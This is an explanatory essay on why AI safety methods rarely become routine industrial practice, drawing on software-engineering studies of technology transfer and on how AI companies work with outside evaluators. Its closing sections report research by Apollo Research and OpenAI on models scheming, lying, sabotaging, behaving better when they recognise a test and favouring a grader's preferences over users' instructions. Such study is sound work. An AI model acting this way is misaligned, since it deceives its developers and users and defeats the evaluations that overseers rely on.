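# Why safety research methods often fail to reach industrial AI practice

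## What it takes for a research method to become routine practice

Research transfer is the movement of a method from the people who devised it into the routine work of a company. In AI safety, the method might be a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, or a way of training the model to refuse. Researchers at universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and AI companies devise these methods. The developers of large AI models would have to use them, as would the much larger number of firms that build products on those models. Many of the methods work in a published study, but no company adopts them. Software engineers have studied the same problem in their own field since the 1980s, so much of what is known about research transfer comes from ordinary software rather than AI.

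### How companies make and change an AI product

A safety method has to fit somewhere in the process of making a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides that process into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed the data to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves towards users by training it on chosen examples, or by rewarding the answers people prefer and penalising the ones they don't. They alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

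Most customers never use a model on its own. They use a system in which the company has joined the model to a chat window, web search, filters and other software, as ChatGPT does with GPT-5. A company can also release one model in several forms, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did in November 2026. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026), the two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A buyer with test results for the model alone would have to guess how either product behaves.

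Before release, the company runs evaluations, which are repeatable tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. Some are benchmarks, which are published evaluations with fixed questions and a scoring rule. Developers commonly report the results in a system card, a document released with the model. After release, they monitor how people use the product and update it, often through further fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of data) and without repeating pre-training. The product customers use may therefore differ slightly from the one the company tested before release.

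Safety methods apply at different points along this line. Training methods change the model itself, for example by removing dangerous material from the data or training the model to resist people who try to trick it. Evaluations produce information, which has no effect until someone acts on it. Filters work outside the model, on its inputs and outputs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

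Researchers use interpretability to look for warning signs in a model's internal computation, not only in its answers. Hazard analysis comes from older safety engineering. One version, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is used to find dangers that arise from interactions among components, people and their surroundings rather than from a single faulty part.

Some of these methods are closer to routine practice than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as an internal practice at numerous AI companies. For STPA it cites only applications in the literature, and it describes interpretability and verification tools as "rarely competitive" in performance. The methods also differ in cost and timing. A company can add a filter to a product already on sale, but a new way of selecting pre-training data has to wait for the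 next large training run and needs approval from people who are spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

### The path from a question to routine use

Several researchers have divided research transfer into steps. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1998) proposes five: creation of a technology, two rounds of evaluation, packaging and support, and diffusion. *A Model for Technology Transfer in Practice* (Gorschek et al., 2006) presents seven, developed while working with two companies in Sweden, the engineering group ABB and Danaher Motion Särö, which makes control systems for automated vehicles. *Industry-Academia Research Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Marijan and Gotlieb, 2022) presents a different seven, based on eight years at Certus, a Norwegian research centre for software testing. None of the three covers AI models.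 The steps below keep what they share and add the decision to release.

| Stage | Who acts | What they must hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Researchers and funders, sometimes with company staff | A problem the company recognises, with a measurable target |
| Building a method | Researchers | Something a stranger can run: code, data, instructions |
| Testing under study conditions | Researchers, often with students as subjects | Evidence of a kind that company staff believe |
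| Trying it in a company | A few employees, and a manager who gives them the time | Results from the company's own work, and a list of what got in the way |
| Entering the release process | Managers and the team in charge of releases | An owner, a place in the schedule, a rule for bad results |
| Maintaining it | The owner, then the owner's successors | Updates as the product changes, and findings for the researchers |

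Suppose a university group wants to know whether chatbots are sycophantic (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth). The question is reasonable, but a product team can't do much with it yet. Marijan and Gotlieb use an example from software testing to show how a broad goal can become a specific research problem. An industrial partner might want to cut the cost of regression testing (re-running old tests after every change) by 20%. The researchers restate this goal as finding a technique that selects fewer tests, so that the run takes 20% less time but still finds as many faults. The requirement to find as many faults is what makes this a research problem. For the chatbot, the equivalent might be to halve the rate at which it endorses a user's mistaken medical belief, without making it argue with users who are right.

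Trials of new methods in software engineering have often lacked realism. Ivarsson and Gorschek, in *Technology transfer decision support in requirements engineering research*, reviewed evaluations of methods for working out what a piece of software should do, and found very few with a realistic scale, application or subjects. Realism had the most room for improvement in the choice of subjects. Researchers and practitioners also prefer different kinds of evidence. In a survey that Pfleeger recounts, Zelkowitz, Wallace and Binkley asked about 90 researchers and software practitioners how they valued various ways of validating a technology. The practitioners favoured case studies, field studies and replicated experiments, while the researchers preferred proofs, simulation and other methods they could apply alone in a laboratory. A research group can therefore do careful work by its own standards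 and still produce nothing that a company would act on.

Gorschek and colleagues tested a method for sorting product requirements by how abstract they are, first in laboratory trials with graduate students. Company staff then saw it in seminars, and the researchers cut about 15% of its contents because they decided that a smaller method people would use was better than a fuller one they might not. Danaher ran a first pilot on about 75 requirements and a second on a real project with 18 developers. The second pilot took about four months and 3,500 hours of work, and the researchers were not directly involved. Upper management had its own seminars because it controlled the resources, and without its support the quality of the research would have made no difference.

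Danaher then put the method into its official process, while ABB began with a trial release in one large project. At this stage, the researchers and their allies in the companies had to supply a five-page quick guide, a database of worked examples, adapted software tools, training sessions on live work, and a plan for measuring use. Each company also needed an expert on site, since staff who get stuck and find no help soon go back to the old way. Little of this work resembles research or leads to a publication. Gorschek and colleagues call it overhead from a researcher's point of view and a necessity from the company's.

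An AI evaluation also needs a rule for what happens when the result is bad. A bad result on a blocking evaluation stops a release, while other evaluations only track progress. Several developers have published such rules as if-then commitments, under which the company will apply certain safeguards, or stop, if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous capability. The sycophancy test could be used in the release process either to track progress or to block a release. Tracking requires a slot in the schedule and someone to read the result, while blocking requires a threshold and someone with the authority to delay a launch if the model fails to meet it.

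Maintenance is easy to forget because papers seldom cover it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, as the model, the software around it and users' behaviour change. Tests also become less useful when their questions leak into training data, when every new model scores near the top, or when models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Somebody at the company has to notice these problems and write new questions, perhaps long after the original researchers have moved on to another project.

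Real projects repeat steps more than a table can show, and people often have to redesign the method after a pilot. Participants in the collaborations wrote these accounts, mostly about work that went fairly well. The accounts are good evidence of what successful transfer involved, but finding out which steps were indispensable would require a comparison with similar projects that skipped them.

### Why most methods can fail without any step being very hard

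A method must get through five steps to move from the first of the six stages to the last. Suppose, as an invented example, that a method has a 0.7 chance of getting through each step it reaches. Its chance of getting through all five is then 0.7^5, or about 17%, so about five in six methods would fail even though no single step is especially hard.

If a funder made one of the five steps certain to succeed, the share of methods that get through would rise only to 0.7^4, about 24%. For half of all methods to get through, each step would need a chance of about 0.87. The real rates, and the years that transfer takes, are a separate and more complicated subject. Some losses are also appropriate, because trials are supposed to screen out methods that don't work.

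### Tried, used regularly, able to change a decision

People use the word "adoption" to mean different things. A company has *tried* a method once somebody there has run it on real work. It *uses the method regularly* when employees run it on schedule without anyone having to argue for it again. A method *can change a decision* when a different result would lead the company to act differently, such as by delaying a release, adding a filter or retraining the model.

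A safety method's value depends mostly on whether it can change a decision, and the usual numbers don't measure that. A count of papers measures how much researchers produce, and citations come largely from other researchers. A download may come from a student or from an automated system that fetches the same file every night, and even a download by an engineer at an AI company doesn't show what the engineer did next. Showing that a method can change a decision requires a record of the decision and some idea of how it would have gone otherwise, which is much harder to get. Diebold, Vetrò and Méndez Fernández (2015), in *An Exploratory Study on Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, started from the observation that there was limited knowledge of how to assess whether a transfer had succeeded.

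A study from medicine gives a rough idea of how far awareness, reported use and actual adherence can differ. *Adherence of doctors to hypertension clinical guidelines in academy charity teaching hospital* found that 92% of participating doctors at one hospital in Khartoum knew of the guidelines on high blood pressure and 71% reported using them, but adherence was only 38%. One hospital is weak evidence about AI companies, but a survey there that measured only awareness or reported use would have made adherence look much higher than it was. Pfleeger mentions a similar gap in software, where organisations had trained developers in methods that the developers then did not really use or used improperly.

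Companies sometimes describe a result that affected a decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model's stronger cyber capabilities as the reason for a wider safety margin in its filters, which also blocks some harmless work. This is better evidence than a citation count, but it is the company's own account, and outsiders can't see what a different score would have led to. If every model passes an evaluation that could have blocked its release, the public record looks much the same as it would if nobody had read the results.

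### Four explanations for the failures

One possible reason so many methods never become routine is that they aren't good enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports this explanation, listing gaps in scientific understanding among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. One study it cites found that models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A company might be right to ignore benchmarks that miss such a change. If this is the main reason, companies should be trying methods and dropping them for technical reasons, and better versions should catch on without outside pressure.

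Companies may instead lack the incentive to adopt safety methods. A developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who never bought the product. On this account, companies know of methods that work but don't use them when they take time or make the product less useful. If so, adoption should jump when a law or a large customer requires it, even if the methods haven't changed.

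Another possible explanation is that companies don't know the methods exist. Engineers may not read the journals, or may not recognise their own problem in the way a paper frames it. If so, better summaries and a few personal contacts would help a lot and take little effort. This explanation could well be true of a small firm that builds on someone else's model but not of a large developer with its own safety researchers.

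The remaining possible explanation is that researchers lack access. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments of AI systems rely on public information and publicly accessible products. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything outsiders can test, and few university groups could pay to repeat a large training run. Researchers without access have to guess at the problem and design methods for conditions they can't observe. If this explanation is right, methods developed inside companies, or with deep access to them, should reach practice noticeably more often than the rest.

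These explanations overlap, which makes the evidence hard to interpret. A method may perform badly on a real product because its designers never had access to one, and a company that gains little from outside scrutiny has no strong reason to give them access. When an engineer says a tool "didn't fit", any of the four explanations could be the reason.

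## How often research reaches industry and what collaborators say goes wrong

Software engineers have timed how long their successful technologies took to spread, searched patents for traces of academic papers, and asked people on joint projects what went wrong. None of these studies measures the share of new methods that companies end up using regularly, which would be the most useful number. But they help show at what point methods fail to reach industry, and some findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies simply haven't heard of the research.

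### How long successful technologies took

The best-known figure comes from Samuel Redwine and William Riddle's 1985 case studies of software technologies from the 1960s and 1970s. According to Pfleeger's summary, a technology took 17 years on average to go from a formulated concept to being ready for wide use, with a range of 11 to 23 years.

Redwine and Riddle divided the path into six phases: basic research, concept formulation, development, internal improvement, improvement with outsiders, and popularisation. They counted popularisation as reaching 40% of the software community and later 70%. The 17 years run from the end of basic research to the point when popularisation can begin, so they exclude both of those phases.

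Pfleeger's main criticism is that they defined "technology" loosely. Their list included the operating system Unix, the general idea of structured programming and a US Air Force regulation, and it isn't obvious what an average over these means. Measuring until a technology reaches 70% of the community allows for some developers having no use for it, but Pfleeger prefers to measure its spread only among the people it suits, since many methods help only some developers. A bigger problem for anyone estimating a new method's chances is that the 17-year average includes only technologies that became widely used. A method whose inventors gave up after three years doesn't affect the average, so it can't be used to estimate how many methods failed.

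Later work gives similar figures. *Impact of Software Engineering Research in Practice* (Kotti, Gousios and Spinellis, 2022) recounts the findings of the Impact Project, a series of studies from the 2000s on how research had influenced software practice. The project found that some ideas needed up to 15 or 20 years, and a lot of re-engineering, before industry could apply them. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, collected later uses of the six phases, including one that shows a 20-year progression for robotic systems. These uses are only partly independent confirmation, because the researchers took the phases from Redwine and Riddle.

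Some technologies spread much faster for reasons other than better evidence. Pfleeger's examples include the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading how well an organisation manages software development, which many companies adopted before anyone had studied its effects. The British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) in safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of their benefit. Zelkowitz, Wallace and Binkley complain in *Impediments to Software Engineering Technology Transfer* that companies often adopt technologies without convincing evidence and ignore others despite published data in their favour. Better evidence might have shortened some of the delays, but clearly not every company was waiting for it.

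### How many papers leave a trace

Kotti and colleagues tried to trace individual papers into industry through patents. They took 11,419 papers published between 1975 and 2017 by four leading software engineering journals and conferences, and searched for them in the references of 304,368 patents in software engineering categories, using digital identifiers, titles and first authors' surnames. They found 1,690 of the papers, about 15%, cited in 4,354 patents, about 1.4% of those searched. When they checked a sample of the matches by hand, about 5% were wrong.

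The 15% could be too high or too low as an estimate of use, and there is no good way to tell which from the patents alone. It could be too high because applicants also cite papers as background or for comparison, and Kotti and colleagues didn't check what each patent had done with the research. Many of the most-cited papers explain a problem without offering a tool for solving it. The estimate could also be too low, because a company can use a testing method for years without patenting anything.

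Among papers that patents cited, the number of patent citations correlated only weakly with the number of academic citations (0.25) and hardly at all with academic awards (0.07). If patent citations are even a rough measure of practical use, academic citations and awards are poor guides to which research industry will use.

Kotti and colleagues also asked researchers about their own papers. They wrote to 475 first authors of highly cited or award-winning papers, and 125 replied, giving 165 responses in total. Authors reported wide practical impact in 29% of responses, some impact in 40% and none in 21%. In the other 10%, they didn't know. Ordinary papers probably have less practical impact, since the survey covered only highly cited or award-winning ones.

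The 69% figure for papers with at least some impact also depends on who replied. If none of the papers whose authors didn't reply had any impact, the share would fall to about 19% (113 of 593 papers). The true share for this prominent group is probably between 19% and 69%, provided the authors judged their own work fairly. Some may have unintentionally overstated their impact, because the questionnaire didn't make clear that a tool had to be in industrial use to count.

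Authors who reported no impact said that some papers rested on wrong assumptions or solved only part of the problem. Some tools were awkward to use, or their creators stopped maintaining them. Other ideas were immature, and nobody had the money to develop them further. One respondent thought that people on most software projects consider their existing processes "good enough" and won't spend time integrating a new one unless they expect a significant benefit. Kotti and colleagues identify insufficient funding and a poor balance of costs and benefits as the two main obstacles.

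A technique's costs can outweigh its benefits to a company because the method is poor or because the incentives are weak. A testing technique that takes a lot of work to find a few extra faults is a poor method. But a technique can also be worth its cost to society and not to the company that pays for it. In ordinary software testing, the company gets much of the benefit itself, through fewer repairs and happier customers. With an AI safety method, more of the benefit may go to outsiders, so the company would have less reason to put in the same effort.

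Lack of awareness also matters, at least for papers that nobody brings to a company in person. Kotti and colleagues report that Beecham and colleagues interviewed practitioners at ten companies about research on software teams spread across countries. The practitioners considered the research useful, but none had consulted it. They relied on books, blogs, forums and their own experience.

### What goes wrong when researchers and companies work together

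In joint projects, lack of awareness is largely not a problem, because the company has met the researchers and knows what they are offering. If the main obstacle were that companies don't know about the research, most of these projects should end with the company using the method.

Garousi, Petersen and Ozkan (2016), in *Challenges and best practices in industry-academia collaborations in software engineering*, reviewed 33 papers published between 1995 and 2014 about experiences of such collaborations. They sorted the difficulties into ten themes and the advice into 17. The most common recommendations included holding regular workshops with the company, getting support from management and researching real problems. Other recommendations included showing the company an explicit benefit, working on its premises, and finding a champion, someone inside the company who pushes the project along.

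Three years later, Garousi, Pfahl and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing industry-academia collaborations in software engineering*, turned the ten themes into a questionnaire. For each project they reported, respondents rated how much each kind of challenge had harmed it, from 0 (none) to 4 (very high). The final sample had 64 respondents and 101 projects in 21 countries. The projects were most often about software testing or quality. For 70 projects, the respondent also explained in writing how the challenges had affected the work.

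| Challenge | Average harm (0 to 4) | Written explanations that mention it (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between industry and academia | 1.47 | 20 |
| People and organisation | 1.32 | 6 |
| Lack or loss of commitment | 1.28 | 8 |
| Time, staff and money | 1.27 | 22 |
| Training, experience and skills | 1.13 | 10 |
| Contracts, privacy and intellectual property | 1.13 | 11 |
| Management | 1.09 | 6 |
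| Communication | 1.08 | 3 |
| Research method | 1.08 | 4 |
| Relevance of the research | 0.90 | 5 |

The median rating was 1, or minor harm, for every challenge. Little more than half a point separates the top of the list from the bottom, so the order isn't very meaningful. The survey's conclusion ranks resources first, although mismatch was rated highest. The written explanations are more useful because they describe how a problem delayed a project.

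Much of the mismatch was about time. One respondent said that companies want solutions within three to six months, which makes even a master's thesis hard to fit in and a doctoral project impossible. Another complained that by the time the academics understood all the issues, the company had already solved the problem. The two sides can also want different things after a project succeeds. Garousi and colleagues imagine a new tool that gives the right answer 90% of the time. The company would want someone to make it easy to use and cheap to maintain. The researchers would rather raise its accuracy to 95%, even if that makes it slower or harder to learn, because they would get another paper. The company may then be left with a good prototype that nobody wants to finish.

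Collaborators most often blamed shortages of time and staff. Company employees had their own deadlines and were slow to answer questions, and one left a project because of commercial work. Fourteen of the 101 projects had no funding. A researcher who waits weeks for each reply can easily run out of time before anyone tries the method on real work.

Companies were usually interested at the start. They had initiated 24 of the projects themselves and another 52 jointly with academics. Interest faded later, for instance when key employees found the project meant more work than their normal jobs and gave them little in return. Sometimes the project's champion moved to another post or employer. In one project, staff turnover weakened the link with the company and the research gradually became less relevant to it, which could look like a badly chosen topic to a researcher who saw only the end.

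Even willing staff may not have the authority to adopt a method. One team listed improvements to the way a company wrote its software requirements, but the company couldn't make them all because some would have altered standards across the whole organisation. A change of senior management can bring new goals and leave a project without a purpose. One respondent complained that managers who lacked the background to understand the research still had a large say in the decision.

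Legal and security rules could end a project. One stopped only because two graduate students couldn't get security clearance. Elsewhere, researchers had to do all their development on the company's premises or couldn't connect to its network. One respondent described 10 to 15 internal meetings before a deal was done. In another project, privacy concerns kept specific measurements out of the published paper, which gives other companies less reason to try the method.

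Gaps in skills and knowledge caused trouble for both companies and researchers. Engineers with little training in software engineering undervalued new testing techniques, and bank employees had trouble reading researchers' models of their work. Some academics knew too little about the company's field. In a project for the oil industry, the software engineers and the chemical and mechanical engineers often struggled to understand each other.

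Some researchers arrived with a favourite method and looked for somewhere to apply it. In one project, the academics wanted to use UML, a standard notation for software diagrams, although none of the industrial partners used it. They then spent much of their time learning the partners' systems well enough to diagram them, which left less time for building the tools the partners needed.

Lack of relevance got the lowest harm rating, but companies rarely join projects they consider irrelevant, so the least relevant research would seldom appear in the sample. Lack of relevance could be a much bigger obstacle among published papers in general.

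### What counted as an effect in the company

In the 2019 survey, respondents reported at least one kind of positive impact on the company for 73 of the final 101 projects, or 72%. That is the best figure from the survey's counts, but the paper gives three others: 61% in the abstract, about 68% in one part of the results and 76% in another. The 68% comes from dividing 73 by the 107 entries the researchers had before they removed six. The 76% seems to come from adding the 47 projects with measured benefits to the 30 with benefits described in words, which counts a few projects twice. Neither calculation explains the 61%.

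Some of the benefits were substantial. One project cut the time for end-to-end testing by about 65% in an industrial setting, and another reduced a service's downtime to at most ten minutes a week. But the standard for a positive impact was low. Respondents could count a good result in a case study, and one project's stated impact was a list of factors that help companies introduce a certain kind of testing. Many of these methods had been tried, but the 72% doesn't measure how many companies went on to use them regularly or changed a decision because of them.

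The 20 projects classed as having no impact are also a mixed group. Some had failed to change anything, such as a prototype that its industrial partner never adopted. Others were still running, nobody had formally assessed their results, or the respondent wasn't sure. Any comparison between successes and failures in this survey therefore counts some projects with unknown outcomes as failures.

### Why the advice is weaker than it looks

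Most of this evidence comes from people judging their own projects. The researchers who ran the 2019 survey supplied 46 of its 101 projects themselves, with up to 19 from one person, which they disclosed. Experienced collaborators are a sensible group to ask, but they have reasons to remember years of collaboration as worthwhile. About four in five of the original entries also came from people at universities or research centres, and company staff might have described the same projects differently.

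Projects that collapsed early are also likely to be missing. The survey accepted abandoned projects and encouraged people to report failures, yet over 90% of the projects in it had produced at least one publication. A collaboration that ends after three meetings produces no paper, and perhaps nobody involved thinks of it as a project. The 2016 review has a similar gap because it drew on published experience papers. Garousi and colleagues wanted to add blog posts and other informal accounts to that review but couldn't find enough of them, and concluded that practitioners had written little or nothing on the subject.

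Some studies leave out failures by design. *Successful Engagement of Practitioners and Software Engineering Researchers*, by Garousi, Shepherd and Herkiloglu, describes 26 projects that all had an impact in industry. Such a collection can show what successful collaborators did, but not whether unsuccessful ones did the same things. Regular meetings, for example, may be just as common in projects that have no impact.

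In the 2019 survey, the researchers added up each project's ten harm ratings, giving a total between 0 and 40. They expected projects with a positive impact to have lower totals but found no significant difference. One project with a total of 16 had still increased the number of faults its tests could detect by at least 30%.

The challenges may still matter, because ten minor difficulties can add up to a higher total than one fatal problem. If security clearance is the only obstacle and it ends the project, the total is at most 4, while a successful project with ten minor difficulties scores 10. A project that stops early may also have a low total because it never reached the later problems. The comparison casts doubt on the idea that a team can predict success by counting its difficulties, but it doesn't show whether particular challenges are decisive.

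The evidence for the recommended practices has a different weakness. Respondents rated the effect of each practice from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). Working as a team with the right practitioners had the highest average, 1.39, followed by mutual respect at 1.37. All 15 recommended practices had positive averages, and all four practices that the review had warned against had negative ones. This pattern would appear if the advice is correct, but also if respondents were repeating what everyone in the field already believes.

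Mutual respect may help a project succeed, but people also find it easier to respect partners whose work is going well. One respondent wrote that the company's appreciation had declined over the course of a project, and rated mutual respect as having done moderate harm. The loss of appreciation may have damaged the project, or disappointing results may have caused the loss of appreciation.

In Kotti and colleagues' author survey, respondents reported practical impact for 16 of 18 papers that used action research, in which researchers work on a problem inside the organisation, often as part of the development team. They reported it for 32 of 48 papers that used controlled or natural experiments. This difference fits the advice to put researchers on the company's premises, but the comparison is rough, because the two shares would be identical if only four of the 18 authors had answered differently.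 Companies may also be more willing to let researchers in when they already intend to use the results.

A better test would compare similar projects with and without a given practice. A company with several development teams could introduce the same method to all of them, give half the teams a researcher on site, and check a year later which teams still use it. None of the studies here did anything like this. The results might be surprising, since according to Pfleeger, Zelkowitz found that most of NASA's successful technology transfer had happened outside the mechanisms the agency had set up for it.

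The accounts are still good evidence about how individual projects fail. Participants are well placed to know that a contract took months or that the only interested manager left, and they report such problems across many countries and topics. The accounts also suggest that ignorance of the methods isn't the whole explanation. These companies knew about the methods and had often asked for the research, but many projects ran short of staff time or lost the support of the people who had to act. Ratings and percentages from the same participants are much weaker evidence about how often each problem is decisive, or how much any remedy helps.

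It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to today's AI companies. Respondents described the 101 projects in 2016 and 2017, and Kotti and colleagues finished their author survey in May 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The complaints had changed little by then. Marijan and Sen (2022), in *Industry-academia research collaboration and knowledge co-creation*, still list two separate cultures and misaligned time horizons among the obstacles. The large AI developers employ many researchers, which ought to narrow the cultural gap, but the time gap is probably wider. The median project in the 2019 survey lasted 15 months, while Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 between June and November 2026. A university group that began a 15-month project on Fable 5 would still have most of it left when Fable 5.2 came out.

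## Ways for researchers and companies to work together

In most models of collaboration, researchers and company staff share the work from the start so that the result doesn't arrive too late or solve the wrong problem. Two well-documented models come from ordinary software engineering in Sweden and Norway. AI companies also use other arrangements, in which outsiders more often test a product than help build a method, so the outsiders' independence from the company matters more.

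### Starting from the company's problem

Gorschek and colleagues began their work at Danaher and ABB by watching how people worked and assessing the existing processes, before they had a method to offer. They took care to hear from the quieter groups of staff as well as the vocal ones. Both companies were moving from systems built for individual customers to products for a wider market. Ideas for what the products should do came from customers, sales staff, developers and bug reports. They ranged from vague goals to technical details, which made them hard to compare.

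The researchers and their contacts in middle management turned this problem into a research agenda. Because the managers helped write it, they had a stake in the project and championed it. Researchers and practitioners then designed a solution together. The researchers knew the published work and built on it where they could, and the practitioners could tell whether the result would fit the way the company worked.

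The laboratory trial came next, followed by the review by practitioners, the pilots and the release. This order makes sense because the risk to the company grows with each step. Students found some of the faults without taking up any staff time, whereas a serious fault in the second pilot could have disrupted a four-month project.

The researchers still had to fit the method to each company before its release. They held a one-day workshop at each, where managers and developers tried the method on the company's own requirements. They then spent about a week on the guides, tools and training plans.

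This way of working is slow and depends on a few people. The collaboration with Danaher began in late 2002, and in late 2006 ABB was still waiting for the results of its trial release before deciding on full use. The published account stops at the release. Gorschek and colleagues had planned how to measure use of the method but reported no measurements, so readers can't tell from it whether Danaher's developers kept using the method.

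### What eight years of Certus produced

Marijan and Gotlieb found Gorschek's model useful but wanted more detail, especially about who should do what. Simula Research Laboratory, a public research institute, hosted Certus from 2011 to 2019. Certus had seven partners: five companies, including Cisco and ABB, and two public bodies, the Norwegian customs service and the cancer registry. Its budget of about 21 million kroner a year, or roughly 168 million in total, came from the Research Council of Norway, Simula and the partners, who contributed in kind. Simula supplied six senior researchers, six doctoral students and an engineer.

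The Certus model has seven phases. Researchers and company engineers choose a problem, turn it into a research question with an outline solution, and build and test a prototype. They then connect the prototype to the company's systems and train staff, try to measure the benefit, and spread the tool through the organisation. In the last phase, they look for customers elsewhere.

A joint team of one or two researchers and up to three company engineers does most of the early work. Before the handover, the company forms its own team to own and maintain the tool. At first, Certus set up the joint teams just before development began. The companies then felt less responsible for the problem and were less involved in designing the solution, so Certus started forming the joint teams in the first phase.

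Certus produced five prototype tools that partners deployed, about 100 academic publications and five doctorates. One tool can lead to many papers, so the ratio of papers to tools is not as bad as it looks. Marijan and Gotlieb, for example, cite eight papers in connection with TITAN, a testing tool for Cisco.

TITAN is also their most detailed example. Cisco's engineers had been choosing regression tests largely by hand for a video-conferencing product with a huge number of possible settings. Three of them worked with two researchers and a doctoral student for about two person-years to produce a candidate tool they could test. In evaluation, the tool met the target of cutting test time by 20%. The team realised only afterwards that it had built a plug-in for Eclipse, a program for writing software, while Cisco needed a service that its existing test system could use. Simula had to bring in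 a research engineer and rework the tool.

One quality-assurance team at Cisco adopted TITAN with help from an enthusiastic middle manager, but it spread no further because regression testing wasn't central to that business unit. Nobody could say precisely how much time it saved in practice because other things that affected test time were also changing. Simula then tried to form a company to sell TITAN. Marijan and Gotlieb report that the key researchers didn't want to become entrepreneurs, while Marijan and Sen attribute the failure of Simula's testing start-up to a lack of resources. Both explanations come from people who were there, and both may be true.

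### One partner that stayed and one that left

Marijan and Sen describe 14 "patterns", or practices they recommend, and 14 "anti-patterns", which look sensible but tend to fail. They draw on Certus, on a five-year collaboration around a start-up that makes breathing sensors, and on a European manufacturing project that began in 2020. Their 14 years of experience is a total across the three projects, two of which overlapped. They observed 90 people and interviewed 45.

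The clearest success was with ABB, which joined Certus in 2014 because it wanted a cheaper way to select and schedule tests for its robots. Simula's researchers spent a lot of time at ABB working beside its engineers. One ABB employee took partial leave to do a doctorate under a Simula supervisor. He could explain each side's knowledge to the other, and he helped with the internal politics of getting the research tools into the testing of ABB's painting robots. ABB and Simula started another project together after the Certus funding ended. This is better evidence of value than a partner's praise, because ABB could easily have ended the collaboration then.

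The customs service had a more mixed experience. It wanted to verify that every customs declaration reached Norway's statistics office before going into the archive, so the researchers built a tool called Depict. Staff could connect it to their databases in minutes, and it kept working when the service changed database supplier. A project manager at the customs service called the project "high impact" and said Depict had improved daily work.

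Even so, the customs service left Certus in 2017, two years before the project ended. According to Marijan and Sen, its strategy no longer matched the project's goals, and it saw no value in spending more time on the collaboration. FMC Technologies, which makes control systems for undersea equipment, had left in 2013 for the same reason. The collaboration with the customs service failed in that the partner left, but the tool apparently worked. A company may want one useful tool but not eight years of joint research.

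Marijan and Sen also warn that people who run publicly funded projects are under pressure to please the funder, so progress reports can stay positive after a partner has lost interest. This warning partly applies to their own evidence, since they took part in the collaborations they observed. They also had no comparison group, and ABB may simply have been keener than the other partners from the start.

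### How AI companies work with safety researchers

AI companies use at least five arrangements, often several of them for the same model.

| Arrangement | What the company puts in | What the researchers put in | Usual result | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team inside the company | Salaries, computing power, unreleased models | Full-time work on the company's problems | Tests, filters, training methods | The company controls what they study and publish |
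| Fellowship or hiring | Money, a mentor, some internal access | New ideas and several months of work | A paper, sometimes a new employee | Nobody continues the project when the fellow leaves |
| Outside evaluator | An early version of the model, staff to answer questions | Their own tests and judgement | A report, or a passage in the system card | Too little time or access |
| Government institute | An early version of the model | Security expertise and public authority | Private findings, some public reports | The company can decline if access is voluntary |
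| Rival company | Access to its models | The rival's internal tests | A published comparison | Competition, and reluctance to share details |

An in-house team comes closest to what Gorschek and colleagues recommend. Its members can see the problem firsthand and try a solution on the real model, although they still have to persuade the people who run the product. A fellow can play a role like that of ABB's doctoral student, provided somebody at the company wants the result.

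OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early model versions before release since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named the US and UK government institutes and three independent organisations (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs) as partners in this work. Outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates for launch. They could therefore report a problem while OpenAI still had time to fix it, but OpenAI's answers don't show how often it fixed one.

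### Apollo Research and OpenAI

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they didn't intend. Its *Scheming research* describes a December 2024 evaluation of six leading models, which found that several could scheme when the test strongly pushed them towards a goal. Apollo couldn't then find out alone whether training could prevent this, because the training had to take place on a developer's own models.

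In a joint study published in September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI ran 26 evaluations of covert behaviour, such as lying and sabotage, before and after a new kind of training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini. Some of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because models sometimes behave better when they recognise a test.

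Apollo and OpenAI then studied that problem together. In March 2026, Schoen of Apollo and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which examined how models reason about the way people grade or supervise them. The version that OpenAI published reports that this reasoning increased over part of the training of o3 and newer models, in games and tests of ability as well as in alignment tests. Researchers with access only to the released model couldn't have observed this increase.

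Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions another joint result, which was presumably unwelcome at OpenAI. As one form of training progressed, models could increasingly favour a grader's perceived preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. The result's publication is some evidence that researchers can work closely with a company and still report bad news, but the evidence is weak because outsiders can't count the results that stayed private.

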